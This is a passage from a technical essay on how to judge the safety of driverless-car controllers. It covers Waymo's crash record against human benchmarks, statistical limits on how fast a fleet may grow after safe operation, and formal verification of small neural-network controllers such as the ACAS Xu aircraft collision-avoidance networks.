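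The budget is the most debatable number in this calculation. Two hundred vehicles drive 10 million miles a year, and human drivers average about 0.11 deaths over that distance. Three hundred million clean miles are therefore enough to show that the controller is about as safe as human drivers, yet the formula still limits it to 200 vehicles, because it includes the deaths robotaxis might cause but not those they might prevent. If every robotaxi mile replaced a human-driven mile, a controller proven equal to human drivers would add no expected deaths at any fleet size, and a cap based on deaths would have no purpose. In practice, robotaxis add some miles because they often drive empty between rides. Still, a fixed budget makes the most sense early on, when the record cannot yet rule out a death rate many times the human one (almost 30 times after 10 million miles).

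### What the driverless record shows

Waymo has by far the best public record. Its miles come from five areas, mostly Phoenix (92 million) and the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million). The company takes its own crash data from the reports that federal regulators have required since 2021. It builds the human benchmark from police reports in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures, because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

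*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or had the automation switched off left 736. They read each description and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of these cases. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that 64 of that 22% involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates.

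| Outcome | Source | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo, 271.3 million miles | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | Waymo, 271.3 million miles | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo, 271.3 million miles | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crash worth reporting to police | Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

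The reduction in injury crashes has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers had already found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. The largest reduction is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against 404 expected. The smallest is in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against 169 expected. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and Teoh and colleagues found that its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did but were still hit from behind 60% as often.

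Critics often object that the average human driver is too easy a benchmark, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles. Old cars therefore explain little of the difference, though the comparison isn't fully independent, because Waymo worked on it with the reinsurer Swiss Re. No comparable rate exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

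Estimates of Waymo's safety advantage can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo calculates 90% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but they also use different benchmarks. Waymo adjusts its benchmark towards the areas where it drives, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. If Waymo's cars spent most of their time on crowded central streets, where human drivers crash more, the 35% figure understates their advantage. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

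None of this applies to other companies. Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes in the same data and Zoox had 10, but nobody outside those companies can turn the counts into rates, because no national rule requires companies to report miles driven. For this reason, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal monitoring.

### Deaths

The most impressive figure in the table, 95%, combines deaths with serious injuries. The percentages imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance can't explain that gap, since even a fleet with a true average of nine would seldom have as few as three. This is strong evidence about severe crashes as a group, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

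At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would average about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so a record with no deaths would only just reach the 95% bound. The earlier IIHS data contained no deaths, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 58% chance of causing none in 50 million miles.

Waymo's later record includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. Whether this death belongs in the calculation depends on which deaths the regulator wants to limit. If it counts every death in a crash that involves a Waymo, and this was the only one, the upper limit is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. If it counts only deaths that the controller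 caused, this one is probably excluded and the limit is again 1.1. But the human rate must then exclude the same kind of death, which makes the standard stricter. Either way, the national average is a poor match, because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

The fall in serious injuries is still the best indirect evidence about deaths, because both tend to come from the same violent crashes. Waymo has nearly eliminated two important types of these crashes, collisions at intersections and single-vehicle crashes. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries would fail if a controller had a rare fault that could kill without first causing many serious injuries. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision, a situation so unusual that ordinary crash rates could hardly have shown how the car would handle it. A reviewer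 could look for such a fault in a readable controller's rule for pulling over, but to find it in an opaque controller, someone has to think of the situation and test it.

### New software and new cities

A bound on the death rate applies only to the version of the software that drove the miles. Waymo's cars now drive about 51 million miles in three months. If the company changed its controller substantially every quarter, each version could at best show a rate below 5.9 deaths per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate. Waymo would have to leave the controller unchanged for about 16 months to drive the 275 million miles needed to show a rate below the human one. A death would probably lead to an update too, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that the redesign could make the old fatality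 data obsolete.

They also fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human test driver took over, to follow the trend across versions. They found the forecasts useful for planning tests, but the trend is unreliable as evidence of safety. A test driver who comes to trust an improving controller may react too slowly when it does go wrong, so disengagements can fall even if the danger doesn't.

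Throwing away all earlier miles after every update would be wasteful, and counting them all would be rash. Zhao and colleagues add one more number, the assessor's confidence $\phi$ that the new version, or the same version in a new city, is no worse than the old. Start with the 69 million miles that were enough for the original claim:

- If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles.
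- At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million.
- At 80%, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is higher than the 69 million the old version needed from scratch because the old version started with 90% prior confidence, while the assessor says only that the new one is probably no worse. Driving the old version further doesn't always help the case for the new one, because the pessimistic explanation for an extremely long clean record is that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one is not.

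Opacity matters most when a controller is updated. When engineers change a rule in readable software, they can often trace what else depends on it, so 99% confidence in the new version may be reasonable. Retraining can shift weights throughout a network, and nobody can list the situations in which the car will now behave differently. Confidence in the retrained version has to come from running both versions through the same tests, and it's hard to see how a test suite of ordinary size could justify 99% for events as rare as deaths.

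Changes of place and season are easier, because people can measure weather and traffic even if they can't read the controller. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in winter and must now be shown to be reliable in summer, in the same city and with the same software. In their example, adverse situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they assign 90% confidence to the claim that the car fails no more often in summer. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence from 84% to 90%, and beyond that more winter driving adds almost nothing. They were testing for a failure rate of one in 1,000 scenarios, which is far above the rates that matter for deaths. They leave software updates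 to future work.

Their example also moves from harder conditions to milder ones, which is the easier case. A company moving from Phoenix to a snowy city can't claim the new conditions are no worse. Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles contain next to no evidence about driving in snow. Even a different type of road can matter. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites.

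### What a coarse log hides

All of these methods assume that the log describes failures properly. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. They ask what happens if the log records that the monitor failed but not which kind of failure it was.

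Until a failure occurs, assessors with coarse and detailed logs need the same number of correct decisions to reach 95% confidence. After one failure, an assessor with the coarse log can regain that confidence after a finite number of further successes. An assessor whose detailed log shows that the failure was a missed danger can't regain it without first ruling out that good monitors *never* miss a danger. If they never do, the miss proves that this monitor isn't good, however many successes follow. An assessor with evidence that even good monitors occasionally miss dangers and raise false alarms can regain confidence, but in one example this takes about 1,000 times as many successes as an assessor with the coarse log would require.

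The infinite result comes from a very pessimistic reading of weak prior evidence, and an assessor can avoid it by justifying a minimum rate for each type of failure. The practical danger is overconfidence, because a company that reports only its total number of failures can appear to have recovered from a failure when a fuller log wouldn't support that. The units also differ. Salako and Muhammad count decisions by a monitor, and nobody has worked out how many wrong decisions lead to a crash.

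Even a detailed log can be hard to label. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been pointless, and the company has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad also limit their results to the period between significant software updates. A log therefore needs the software version and driving conditions for every mile, and the type of every failure, to be useful for setting a cap, but the federal crash reports don't include mileage.

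## How fast may a fleet grow on the evidence of its own safe operation?

No company can drive hundreds of millions of miles before it puts its first vehicles on the road, so companies start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how quickly a fleet can grow this way for a given level of risk. They call the process confidence bootstrapping, because a little confidence justifies a little driving, and safe driving then justifies more. Their formulas give a growth limit for any fleet with a clean record. But the formulas start from a belief that is hard to defend for a large neural network, and they no longer apply after the first mishap.

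### Confidence in the next stretch of driving

An upper limit on the mishap rate is a claim about all future driving. Bishop and colleagues instead consider the probability that the fleet completes a stated amount of further driving without a mishap. Supporting this narrower claim takes far less evidence, and it may be enough for a regulator who reviews a permit every year.

Before the vehicles start operating, the assessor estimates $P$, the probability that the controller has no dangerous fault and so will never cause a mishap. (Burst tyres and other people's reckless driving don't count.) With probability $1-P$ the controller does have such a fault, and sooner or later it will cause a mishap. The assessor makes no claim about how soon. If a faulty controller causes mishaps at a rate of $q$ per mile, then after $T$ clean miles the probability of another $kT$ clean miles is

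$$R = \frac{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{(k+1)T}}{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{T}}$$

The denominator is the probability of the clean record so far, and the numerator is the probability that the record is still clean after the further driving.

Because $q$ is unknown, conservative Bayesian inference uses the value that makes $R$ lowest. That value is intermediate, because a controller with a high $q$ would probably have had a mishap already, and one with a tiny $q$ would probably complete the next stretch without one. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that spreading the doubt over many values of $q$ can't give a lower $R$ than assigning it all to the worst value. If the doubt covers a range, a clean record makes the safer values in that range more likely, which raises $R$.

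Suppose $P = 0.9$, the fleet has driven a million miles without a mishap, and the regulator is considering another five million, so that $k = 5$. The worst value of $q$ is then about 0.37 mishaps per million miles. A controller that bad had a 69% chance of a clean first million miles, and

$$R = \frac{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.69^{6}}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.69} = \frac{0.911}{0.969} \approx 0.94$$

The regulator can be at least 94% confident that the next five million miles will pass without a mishap. For a given $P$, this confidence depends only on the ratio of future to past driving, so 1,000 miles without a mishap would give the same confidence in the next 5,000. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation over which the required confidence holds. The horizon is $k$ times the amount of past operation, where $k$ depends only on $P$ and the required confidence.

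Using the worst value of $q$ gives much lower confidence than treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which an assessor might do with no idea how bad a faulty controller could be. Treating them as equally likely leads to optimistic conclusions, even though it implies that a faulty controller fails on half of its trips on average. A controller that bad would fail almost at once, so a short clean record nearly rules it out. With $P = 0.5$ and 1,000 clean trips, this assumption gives 99.95% confidence in the next 1,000 trips, while the worst case gives 83%. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against this kind of "ignorance prior" for this reason.

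### Growth shortens the horizon

If the fleet stays the same size, a horizon of five times past operation covers the five years after one clean year. A growing fleet does the same amount of driving sooner.

Take a factory that adds 100 vehicles a year at a steady rate. After $t$ years the fleet has accumulated $100t^2/2$ vehicle-years, which is 50 after the first year. With $k = 5$, those 50 support another 250, for a total of 300. The fleet reaches 300 vehicle-years when $100t^2/2 = 300$, or after 2.45 years, so at the end of the first year the horizon is only another 1.45 years. In general, if $h$ is the horizon in calendar time,

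$$(t+h)^2 = (k+1)\,t^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t$$

If output is steady, the horizon in years does not depend on the production rate, because a fleet that grows ten times as fast also accumulates experience ten times as fast.

The table, from Bishop and colleagues, gives the $P$ an assessor needs for each $k$ and confidence level. With a fixed fleet, the horizon after one year is $k$ years.

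| $k$ | Horizon after one year of steady growth | $P$ for 90% confidence | $P$ for 95% | $P$ for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 years | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.45 years | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 year | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 5 months | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 5 weeks | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | 1 week | 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

To predict safety over a period 100 times as long as the record, an assessor needs a $P$ almost as high as the confidence required, so the record adds almost nothing. In the bottom row, a $P$ of just 7% gives 95% confidence over further operation equal to 4% of the record. An assessor with a low $P$ can therefore still allow a fleet to grow, but only very slowly.

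Robotaxi fleets often grow by a percentage each year rather than by a fixed number of vehicles. The same reasoning then gives a horizon of $D\log_2(k+1)$, where $D$ is the time the fleet takes to double. This horizon doesn't get longer as the fleet accumulates clean miles. To keep the horizon at one year or more, a regulator can let the fleet double no faster than every six months if $k$ is 3, every year if $k$ is 1, and roughly every four years if $k$ is 0.2.

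Waymo's total driverless miles rose by about 23% in the three months to June 2026, a pace that doubles them in ten months. At that pace, a one-year horizon requires a $k$ of about 1.3, and 95% confidence then requires a $P$ of about 0.85. That value isn't absurd, but the calculation also assumes that the software doesn't change and that the record has no mishaps.

Nevada's jump from 10 vehicles to 5,000 is much too fast for any plausible $P$ if Tesla's Las Vegas driving is the only evidence counted. Ten cars could have accumulated at most 240 clean vehicle-days between the two orders. With $k = 5$, that supports another 1,200 vehicle-days, which 5,000 vehicles would use up in less than six hours.

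### From one test vehicle to nine

Bishop and colleagues also work through the first months of a road test. The decision maker is 80% confident that the controller causes no more than one accident per 100 million km, and wants 90% confidence that each stage of the test will be free of mishaps. For a short test, that rate is close enough to zero to use 80% as $P$, and the table then gives $k = 3$.

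One vehicle runs for a month. That vehicle-month supports three more, so three vehicles run in the second month. The fleet now has four vehicle-months, enough to support 12 vehicles for a month, but the example uses a more cautious nine. After the third month the total is 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39. If the fleet stays at nine vehicles, it can run for 4.3 more months before it reaches the horizon, and each clean month extends the horizon.

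The chance of a mishap over the whole test is at most about 20%, however many stages it has, because there is an 80% chance that the controller is sound.

The rule can't authorize the first month, though, because there is no experience yet to multiply by three. In the worst case, the first vehicle is deployed with only 80% confidence, less than the 90% the decision maker wanted. A human safety driver would reduce the danger, but the record would then reflect the combined skill of the controller and the driver. Somebody still has to decide when to remove the driver, and at that point the controller has no record of driving alone.

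### When production suddenly rises

With $k = 5$, a company that has been adding vehicles at a steady rate for five years has a horizon of 7.2 years. If it then opens a second identical factory, the horizon drops to 5.8 years. If it quadruples production instead, the horizon drops to 4.5 years, and it takes three more years without a mishap to get back to 7.2. If the company announces the increase in advance, the horizon starts to shrink earlier, as soon as the horizon reaches the planned opening date.

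The drop is much larger when mass production follows a small pilot. In another example, five vehicles work for 24 months on a closed site such as a mine. The horizon would be ten years if the fleet stayed at five, but it falls to about ten months when the company starts adding ten vehicles a month. If ten months is too short, the company can phase in production, adding three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that. The horizon then never falls below 15.4 months, but the fleet has 41 vehicles a year into production instead of 125.

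A short horizon gives the decision maker less time to notice a problem, or to slow production, before the risk exceeds the accepted level. Ten months is uncomfortably short for a regulator that needs six months to amend a permit. A short horizon doesn't mean that a mishap is likely when it ends.

### Can anyone believe that a neural network has no dangerous faults?

All of these figures depend on $P$. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest estimating it from a developer's earlier products, if they were similar and turned out to have no dangerous faults, or from verification methods known to catch a certain share of faults. They concede that such evidence isn't widely available. Bishop and colleagues also point out that confidence in carefully developed software can be badly misplaced. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of not starting properly, and the first version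 of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Bishop and colleagues don't expect a substantial $P$ for a large learned controller on public roads, because the controller depends on machine learning and dangerous traffic situations can be very complex. They consider a substantial $P$ plausible for vehicles that do a simple job on a closed site, where engineers can thoroughly verify a simple monitor that stops the vehicle in front of an obstacle. The method therefore suits a driverless truck in a mine much better than a robotaxi.

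Their substitute for robotaxis, used in the example of the nine test vehicles, is for the assessor to claim that the mishap rate is probably below a very low limit $q_S$, instead of claiming that it is zero. This works only while $q_S$ times the planned driving distance is close to zero. With a limit of one accident per 100 million km and vehicles that drive 10,000 km a month, it is a fair approximation for the first 100 vehicle-months, which add at most about one percentage point to the risk of an accident.

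After that, $q_S$ limits the confidence the company can reach. The worst case assumes a sound controller's rate is exactly $q_S$, so confidence in a clean stretch of $T_f$ km can never exceed $(1-q_S)^{T_f}$, however long the existing clean record is. For robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) a year, 95% confidence in a clean year is impossible once the fleet has more than about 60 vehicles. For 5,000 vehicles, the highest possible confidence is 2%. To exceed these limits, the company has to justify a lower $q_S$ with other evidence, such as simulation or verification of particular safety properties.

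That ceiling is more than a quirk of the method. One fatal accident per 100 million km is close to the human average, and 5,000 human drivers covering the same distance would almost certainly have at least one too. "No mishaps" is a sensible target for a small fleet or a simple machine, but regulating a large robotaxi fleet requires a different calculation, in which the regulator decides how many mishaps are acceptable.

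Even when $P$ is doubtful, a small trial quickly exposes a terrible controller. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine avionics software with a 90% chance of being free of catastrophic faults and a 10% chance of having a fault that makes it fail on one flight in 100. That risk would be unacceptable with passengers on board. But software that bad has only a 5% chance of completing 300 flights without a failure, so 300 clean flights make it much less likely that the software has such a fault. The same trial provides almost no evidence about faults that appear once in a million flights.

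### The software and the streets have to stay the same

Like the bounds on the mishap rate, the confidence horizon holds only while the software and conditions stay the same. Many fleets break this assumption by expanding from easy streets to hard ones. Even without a deliberate change, a single test vehicle can't sample all the places where the later fleet will drive. The earliest miles are therefore the least representative, yet they support the fastest percentage growth.

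Bishop and colleagues would count the operating record from before a change if the company can show that safety is no worse after it. That is hard to show for an opaque controller's software. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) extends the approach to changed systems where the assessor has some prior confidence that there are no faults.

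### After the first mishap

A single mishap caused by the controller proves that it has a dangerous fault, so $P$ falls to zero. The assessor never estimated how bad a faulty controller might be, so in the worst case it is very bad and no confidence remains. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage. When a product with a reputation for near-perfect safety fails, its owner normally either withdraws and fixes it or shows that the design wasn't to blame or that the fault is rare enough to accept.

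Bishop and colleagues' defence is convincing early on. If the target is one serious accident per 100 million km, a company that has one within the first 100,000 km should stop. The defence becomes less convincing as the fleet grows. A controller that exactly meets the target has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million km and a 50% chance by 70 million. An accident in that period could be bad luck, or the controller could be ten times worse than the target. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two. After many times 100 million km, the problem goes away because there are enough accidents to calculate a rate in the ordinary way.

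Other conservative methods allow confidence to recover after a mishap because they never assume a mishap rate of zero. In the example of a single death, the method of Zhao and colleagues requires over 20 times the original mileage for that recovery. Salako and Zhao found that when tests are correlated, confidence in a mishap rate can still approach certainty after some failures.

The number of correct decisions needed to restore confidence after a failure also depends on how detailed the company's log is. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a safety monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. With a coarse log, it takes about 10 billion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence, but with a detailed log it takes at least 10 trillion or so. They recommend their calculations for staged rollouts, but a regulator who relied on the coarse log could let a fleet start growing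 again far too soon.

These extensions give limits on a failure rate rather than a confidence horizon, so they don't directly show how many vehicles may run next month. They also apply to a controller that stays unchanged, while most companies would change it after a serious crash. Treating the repaired version as new and starting again with the old $P$ isn't cautious enough. The crash showed that the company's development process let a dangerous fault through, which is a reason to start with a lower $P$. Bishop and colleagues add that repairs may not steadily improve a machine-learning system, and that its mishap rate could go up and down from one version to the next.

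### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects this way of justifying expansion. In his *SCSC Talk* (2022), given to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, he argues that expanding tests in stages on the basis of mishap-free driving exposes other road users to undue risk. He makes the same objection to arguments that a system is "probably perfect" and to releasing software updates in phases. He proposes to bootstrap on the safety case instead, expanding a fleet as the argument for its safety gets stronger. Bishop and colleagues thank Koopman for comments on earlier versions of their paper, so the two camps know each other's work.

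The example of the nine test vehicles supports his objection. Its horizon of 39 vehicle-months corresponds to 390,000 km. Drivers who have one fatal accident per 100 million km would have a 0.4% chance of causing a fatal accident over that distance. If the mishap is a fatal crash, the decision maker accepts a risk of up to 10%, about 25 times as much. The real risk may be far lower, but the calculation can't rule out the higher figure, and the pedestrians who share the road with the vehicles haven't agreed to it.

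Defenders of bootstrapping could reply that the regulator can demand more than 90% confidence. If it demands 99.6%, to match the human risk, then with $k = 3$ the assessor needs a $P$ of about 99.2% before the first vehicle goes out, and the test driving only halves the remaining doubt. Nearly all the confidence must come from earlier engineering evidence, which is what Koopman wants the decision to rest on. I think this settles most of the dispute in his favour for fatal crashes. For more frequent and less serious mishaps, such as scraped bumpers, a 10% risk is easier to accept, and more of the confidence can come from the clean record.

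His alternative still needs a first stage, because a safety case for an opaque controller will contain claims that only driving can confirm. A company therefore has to start driving before it can be certain of those claims.

### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe how a company could responsibly deploy automated cars without being certain they are safe. The usual standard, positive risk balance, is that automated cars should be safer than human drivers. They argue that no company can prove this before deployment. One reason they give is that machine learning provides no design that people can understand, so engineers can't trace a test back to what the designer intended. Under a positive trust balance, the company needs good grounds to expect acceptable safety, and it accepts stricter duties after launch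 to make up for the missing proof.

The approach combines as much validation as is practicable with rigorous engineering, feedback from operation, and a strong safety culture. Koopman and Wagner use a hypothetical company to show why validation is not enough. The company simulates 10 billion miles, records 100 million miles of road data, and completes 10 million miles of road testing without incident. If there are 100 kinds of dangerous event and each happens on average once per 100 million miles, the recorded data would miss about 37 of them. One of those 37 would occur about every 2.7 million miles, so a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis would encounter these untested events about 18 times a year.

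The company therefore has to learn from events that come before a crash. Koopman and Wagner want it to track safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case, and to investigate every incident, including near misses. If near misses are 100 times as common as crashes, the company can detect a worrying trend in far fewer miles. They also accept small pilot deployments if the company expects even the pilot to be safe and uses it to find problems. Like Bishop and colleagues, they would start small, but they wouldn't accept the absence of crashes as justification for expanding the fleet. The disagreement is therefore narrower than Koopman's talk suggests.

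The weak point of their approach is that it doesn't specify how many vehicles a pilot may have, how fast the pilot may grow or how many near misses should stop it. Near misses predict crashes only if the ratio between the two is stable, and retraining a controller could change that ratio without anyone noticing. An outsider can hardly measure a company's safety culture, as California found when it accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

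A regulator could use the two approaches together. California already requires a certain mileage before a company can move up to its next permit, but that threshold doesn't limit how many vehicles the company may then add. A confidence horizon would set that limit, and the permit could also require the company to stop adding vehicles as soon as an indicator crosses a level agreed in advance. Growth would then stop after too many near misses, rather than only after a crash that reduces $P$ to zero.

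## How far can formal verification go on a neural network controller?

A mathematical proof would be the strongest basis for confidence in a controller before it drives. In formal verification, a computer proves that a program obeys a stated rule. For a neural network controller, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a set of safe outputs, and a tool tries to prove that every input in the region leads to a safe output. Such a proof covers inputs that no test vehicle has met, and it does not require anyone to understand the network's weights. Today's tools can find these proofs for small controllers with a few measured inputs, but they prove much weaker properties for networks that work from camera images.

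### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a controller with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and two internal units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad u = h_1 - h_2$$

The output $u$ is an acceleration, and negative values mean braking. The rule to prove is that the car never speeds up, so $u$ must never be above 0.

The quickest method is to compute the range of each unit and combine the ranges. Since $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1, while $h_2$ lies between 0 and 2. The command $u$ therefore lies between −2 and 1, which doesn't rule out acceleration. But $u$ can't reach 1. That would require $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, and $h_1$ is 1 only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, which makes $h_2$ equal to 1 too. The method misses this because it ignores that the two units share the same inputs.

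Splitting the problem on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ fixes this:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $u = (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2) = -2x_2$.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $u = -(x_1 + x_2)$.

Neither expression can be positive, so the rule holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

Modern tools use tighter bounds to avoid splitting where they can. They can replace the bend in $h_1$ with a straight line that never lies below it, here $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$. That gives $u \le \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac32 x_2$, which is at most 0.5. This is closer to the true maximum of 0 than the first bound, but the tool still has to split once to finish the proof.

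### Why the number of cases can explode

Engineers call a unit like $h_1$ a ReLU (rectified linear unit). Each one has two cases, so a network with $n$ of them can have up to $2^n$ combinations of cases. The 30 units in the car-following network of Zhu and colleagues give about a billion combinations, though few of these can occur in a network with a single layer. With 300 units in several layers, the theoretical maximum is about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

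No known shortcut works for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete by turning a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a neural network. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, and asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

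equals 1 when at least one of the three alternatives is true and 0 when none is. A network can add up these results for all the conditions, and asking whether its output can reach the number of conditions amounts to solving the puzzle. A tool that could quickly verify *every* network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly too, and most computer scientists doubt that any program can.

This result concerns the worst case, and practical networks are often easier to verify. The Reluplex algorithm lets units temporarily break the $\max$ rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Meanwhile, it tightens the bounds on other units, which leaves many of them with only one possible case. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest.

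### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" describes tests of Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers worried that certified aircraft computers wouldn't have enough memory for it. They replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five measurements (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

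| Rule | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two rules) | 42 for each rule | 84 proofs |
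| Advice is consistent within a particular region (six rules) | 1 for each rule | 4 proofs, 1 counterexample, 1 timeout |

That makes 130 proofs in 171 checks. Some took very long, including one that needed 50 hours for a single network.

The 35 counterexamples turned out to be harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may recommend a turn for slightly longer than necessary. The engineers decided that this was acceptable and that the rule had been too strict. The single counterexample in the last row was a real fault, in which a network's output differed from the lookup table it was meant to copy, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. A verification tool can't distinguish a real fault from an overly strict rule, so someone still has to judge whether each rule is right.

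Each of the ten rules concerns one piece of advice at one moment, and none requires that the aircraft avoid a collision. A series of individually reasonable turns can still end in one. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes an attempt to prove safety over whole encounters, which instead revealed many near mid-air collisions, even assuming perfect sensors and manoeuvres.

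The same work also describes a partial remedy. If the system rounds its measurements to a grid before they reach the network, the controller behaves like a large lookup table, and the verification method works for a network of any size or type. With this rounding, the researchers proved safety in a more limited set of encounters, though performance was usually slightly worse. The networks were meant to replace a lookup table, but this is still a sensible compromise for a controller with only a few inputs.

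### From one command to a whole manoeuvre

Proving safety over time requires a model of the machine as well as the network. A closed-loop reachability tool starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of gaps and speeds. It bounds the commands the network could issue in those states, then uses the equations of motion to enclose every state the machine could reach before the next command. That enclosure becomes the starting set for the next step. If no enclosure within the first five seconds contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for that period.

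An enclosure nearly always includes some states the machine can't reach, and the next step has to treat them as reachable. If each step made the enclosure 10% too wide, after 50 steps it would be about 117 times as wide as it should be. The tool would then fail to prove safety even if the controller were safe. Dividing the starting set into smaller pieces helps, but the tool has to repeat the calculation for each piece.

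*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four reachability tools on 12 problems. All the controllers were small, with at most about 1,000 units. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, settled 21 of the 23 checks its developers reported, 14 by proof and seven by counterexample. One of the proofs covered only part of the starting region. The problems were the same as in 2025, and the returning tools got essentially the same results.

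The problem closest to driving is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 units. A car travelling at 30 m/s is 79 to 100 metres behind one travelling at 32 m/s when the car in front suddenly brakes. All four tools proved that, for the next five seconds, the following car keeps a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds. Each proof took about three seconds or less to compute.

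This is a real proof about a learned controller, but a narrow one. The leader brakes at only about 2 m/s², so it is still moving at roughly 23 m/s when the five seconds end. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the stop, or an emergency stop at 8 m/s².

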